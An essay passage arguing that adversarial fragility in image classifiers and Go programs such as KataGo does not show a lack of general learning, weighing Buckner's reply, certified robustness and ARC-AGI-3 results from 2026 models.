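Some learners can still be better than others at the tasks that actually occur, because the theorem averages over all possible labellings. Nearly all of these look random, with no regularity to learn, yet each gets as much weight as the labelling that separates real cats from real dogs. The theorem also applies equally to people and machines, so it can't reveal a gap between them. Chollet takes it as a reason to state the range of tasks in any claim about general intelligence, since even people are general only relative to the kinds of task they face.

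### The argument from fragility

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A network labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step of the fast gradient sign method, too small to see, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever has the concept of a panda is not moved by invisible changes to a picture of one.
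2. The classifier is moved by them.
3. Therefore the classifier lacks the concept of a panda.
4. Therefore it lacks general learning.

Taken literally, the first premise is false. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, very small perturbations slightly biased people's choices between two versions of a photograph, and those people surely had the concepts involved. People with the concept of a panda also make mistakes in fog. A better premise is that someone with the concept would not confidently change their answer because of something in the image that has nothing to do with being a panda. The second premise is still true, because ordinary classifiers do confidently change their answers in such cases.

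Whether a classifier lacks the concept of a panda depends on what having a concept requires. If it only requires sorting new photographs correctly, the classifier largely has the concept. If it also requires knowing that pandas are animals, or that a panda behind a tree still has legs, an ordinary ImageNet classifier lacks the concept even if no perturbation ever fools it, because all it can do with "panda" is assign a score. This is a simpler reason to deny it the concept than its failures on adversarial examples.

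### Buckner's reply

The philosopher Cameron Buckner disputes that the changes are irrelevant to the right answer. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), he starts from the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. If a perturbation adds patterns that usually appear in photographs of gibbons, a network that answers "gibbon" is responding to real evidence, even though the change seems irrelevant to people.

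Buckner suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the way a network processes an image. He does not conclude that networks are right to use them. Lens flare is a similar artefact in photography. It isn't an object in the scene, but someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. Whether researchers should remove a pattern, ignore it or study it depends on how it arises, so Buckner asks for a theory of these artefacts.

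One answer to Buckner is that his reply covers only some perturbations. Nakkiran made perturbations that fooled one network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the correct labels. If a network changes its answer because of a quirk in its weights, no hidden evidence supports the new answer.

Even when the patterns are real, a pattern can predict "gibbon" in a collection of photographs without being part of what makes an animal a gibbon, just as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray can predict pneumonia without being part of the disease. If a photograph of a panda also contains a faint pattern that predicts "gibbon", the animal is still a panda. A viewer who could see both and had the concept would give more weight to the visible animal. The classifier has learned a statistical rule that works well for a certain set of photographs, and the attacker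 has made an image for which that rule no longer matches the concept.

This second answer relies on people already knowing what counts as a panda. It is much weaker for tasks in which an outside measurement determines what is correct, such as predicting from a scan whether a patient will fall ill. In those tasks, a pattern that no doctor can see might be a discovery. Buckner's reply therefore shows that responding to invisible changes doesn't always mean a classifier has learned nothing real, but it doesn't show that the classifier has the concept of a panda.

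### A robust system that learns nothing new

The last step, from lacking the concept to lacking general learning, is the weakest. Robust systems without general learning are easy to build, so the two do not necessarily go together.

Suppose a program distinguishes handwritten 1s from 0s, both drawn in white on black, by the average brightness of 16 pixels in the middle. A 1 has ink there and a 0 usually doesn't, so the program answers "1" whenever the average is above 0.5. If a digit's average is 0.9, changing each pixel by less than 0.4 can't change the answer, because the average stays above 0.5.

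Larger networks can have such guarantees too. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained a network to read all ten digits and proved that it would misread fewer than 5.8% of test images under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network can't read letters, and the guarantee wouldn't help it learn to.

These systems show that robustness isn't enough for general learning. They don't refute the argument from fragility, which is only that general learning requires robustness. Refuting it would take a fragile system that still learns new tasks well.

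### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go programs are often cited in this debate because they combine great skill with crude mistakes. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

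*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. The first version won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well beyond the best human players, and 72% at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

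The adversary is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

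KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, an updated adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network's focus on small regions of the board. The table shows how often the adversaries won.

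| Version of the Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The repairs helped. The newly trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the program had 4,096 visits. But every repaired version still lost many games to some form of the ring attack. The adversaries varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations minor and no harder to defend against, but each was partly new to the programs.

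This is better evidence for a missing concept than the panda. Buckner's reply doesn't apply, because every stone is visible and the rules of Go determine which group dies. There is also evidence about what is missing. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer reports that in many such positions the misjudgement disappears if someone edits the board to break the ring, even when other tactically relevant features stay the same. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn.

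The comparison with people is imperfect because the adversary practised against an opponent that never changed, for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor. Nobody can do that to a person, and a person who lost a few games to the same trick would start to look out for it. KataGo can't, because its weights stay fixed during play. It is therefore vulnerable partly because it has stopped learning, which is also why a frozen classifier can't take up a new task. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while it is under attack.

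Their attacks cover KataGo's networks up to May 2024. KataGo's training site lists much stronger networks from March and April 2026, and it is unknown whether ring attacks still work on those. A recent human victory doesn't answer that question. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with a two-stone handicap. He won the deciding game through calm, territorial play, with no sign of a trick, and said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently.

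KataGo is narrow, so it isn't a counterexample to the last step either, but it undermines the opposite inference, that great skill implies understanding.

### Learning a game without instructions

General-purpose vision models are better candidates for a counterexample, because they can do many tasks and perturbed pictures still mislead them. But doing many tasks doesn't establish general learning, since a model's training may have included something similar to each one. A direct test has to measure how quickly the model learns tasks that are new to it.

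ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019, is an attempt to do this. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to make objects fall. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the tasks rely only on basic ideas such as objects and counting.

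ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses simple games with no instructions and no stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Very low scores can therefore mean slow learning as well as no learning.

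At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one reason, found in an analysis of 160 games played by two models that spring. The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from The Decoder, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only limited notes between moves. The other column shows results with the developer's own settings, which let a model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories.

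| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Developer's settings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

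### How much the scores show

Like the argument from reuse, the gap between the two columns raises the question of what counts as the learner. GPT-5.6 Sol scored both 7.8% and 38.3% with the same weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model completes all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first under the official setup. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly, so the higher figures seem a fairer measure of what these systems can learn.

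Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. This distinction makes sense. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-made set of tools for one game, it scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the skill had come from the people who made the tools.

A harder problem is that the test counts actions within a game but not earlier training. Chollet's formula would give a lower score to a model that had practised on thousands of similar games, because it would have more priors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence of such practice. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its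 predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though the results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

The grid puzzles of the earlier versions have a similar weakness, since narrow systems can do well on them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC puzzles for about four hours on one processor. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test set but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network. A good score on these puzzles therefore doesn't prove that a system could learn anything other than grid puzzles.

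General-purpose models have skills far outside the test, which makes this explanation less likely for them. Faisal says that the organisers connect the year's results with new mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Practice on similar games probably explains some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the games in the test are new to the models and come without instructions.

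The tests with perturbed photographs also included Gemini 4 Argon, which misdescribed about half of them. Yet it learns unfamiliar games nearly as efficiently as a capable human beginner, at least with its developer's settings. It is therefore a counterexample to the argument that a model so easily fooled cannot be a general learner.

A defender could answer that the perturbation misleads only the image encoder, while the rest of the model still has the concept of a panda. That may be true, since the model can describe how a panda differs from a dog. But then being fooled by invisible changes doesn't show that a system lacks the concept, so the argument fails at an earlier step.

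### Is narrow success a first step?

If failures on narrow tasks are weak evidence about general learning, successes on them may be equally weak. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists four fallacies. The first is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell takes this criticism from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. On this view, general intelligence also requires common sense, which a system doesn't gain by succeeding at chess or quizzes.

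Image classifiers and Go programs fit her warning well. Accuracy on ImageNet rose for a decade, but the classifiers could still only choose from a fixed list of labels. KataGo became far stronger than any person but still misjudged groups of stones that formed a ring.

The opposing case starts from language models, whose basic training task, predicting the next word, also seems narrow. But predicting words well across the web rewards knowledge of nearly everything people write about. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that larger models were better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. On this view, training on a narrow objective gradually produces general learning as data and computing increase. Mitchell counts GPT-3, the model in that paper, among the systems that people wrongly hailed as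 a step towards general intelligence, but its successors now learn ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people.

That is serious evidence against the view that no such path exists, but weaker evidence that scale alone was responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose about fivefold, with no change in size, because it could retain its own reasoning, and newer models also had more training in working through problems step by step. It also doesn't justify the inference that Mitchell criticises. In 2020, language models and image classifiers both had impressive scores on narrow benchmarks, and nobody could have told from those scores which of the two would lead to systems that learn new games.

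These tests still cover a small range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games on simple grids, while people can do tasks as different as cooking, nursing and negotiating with a landlord. The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.
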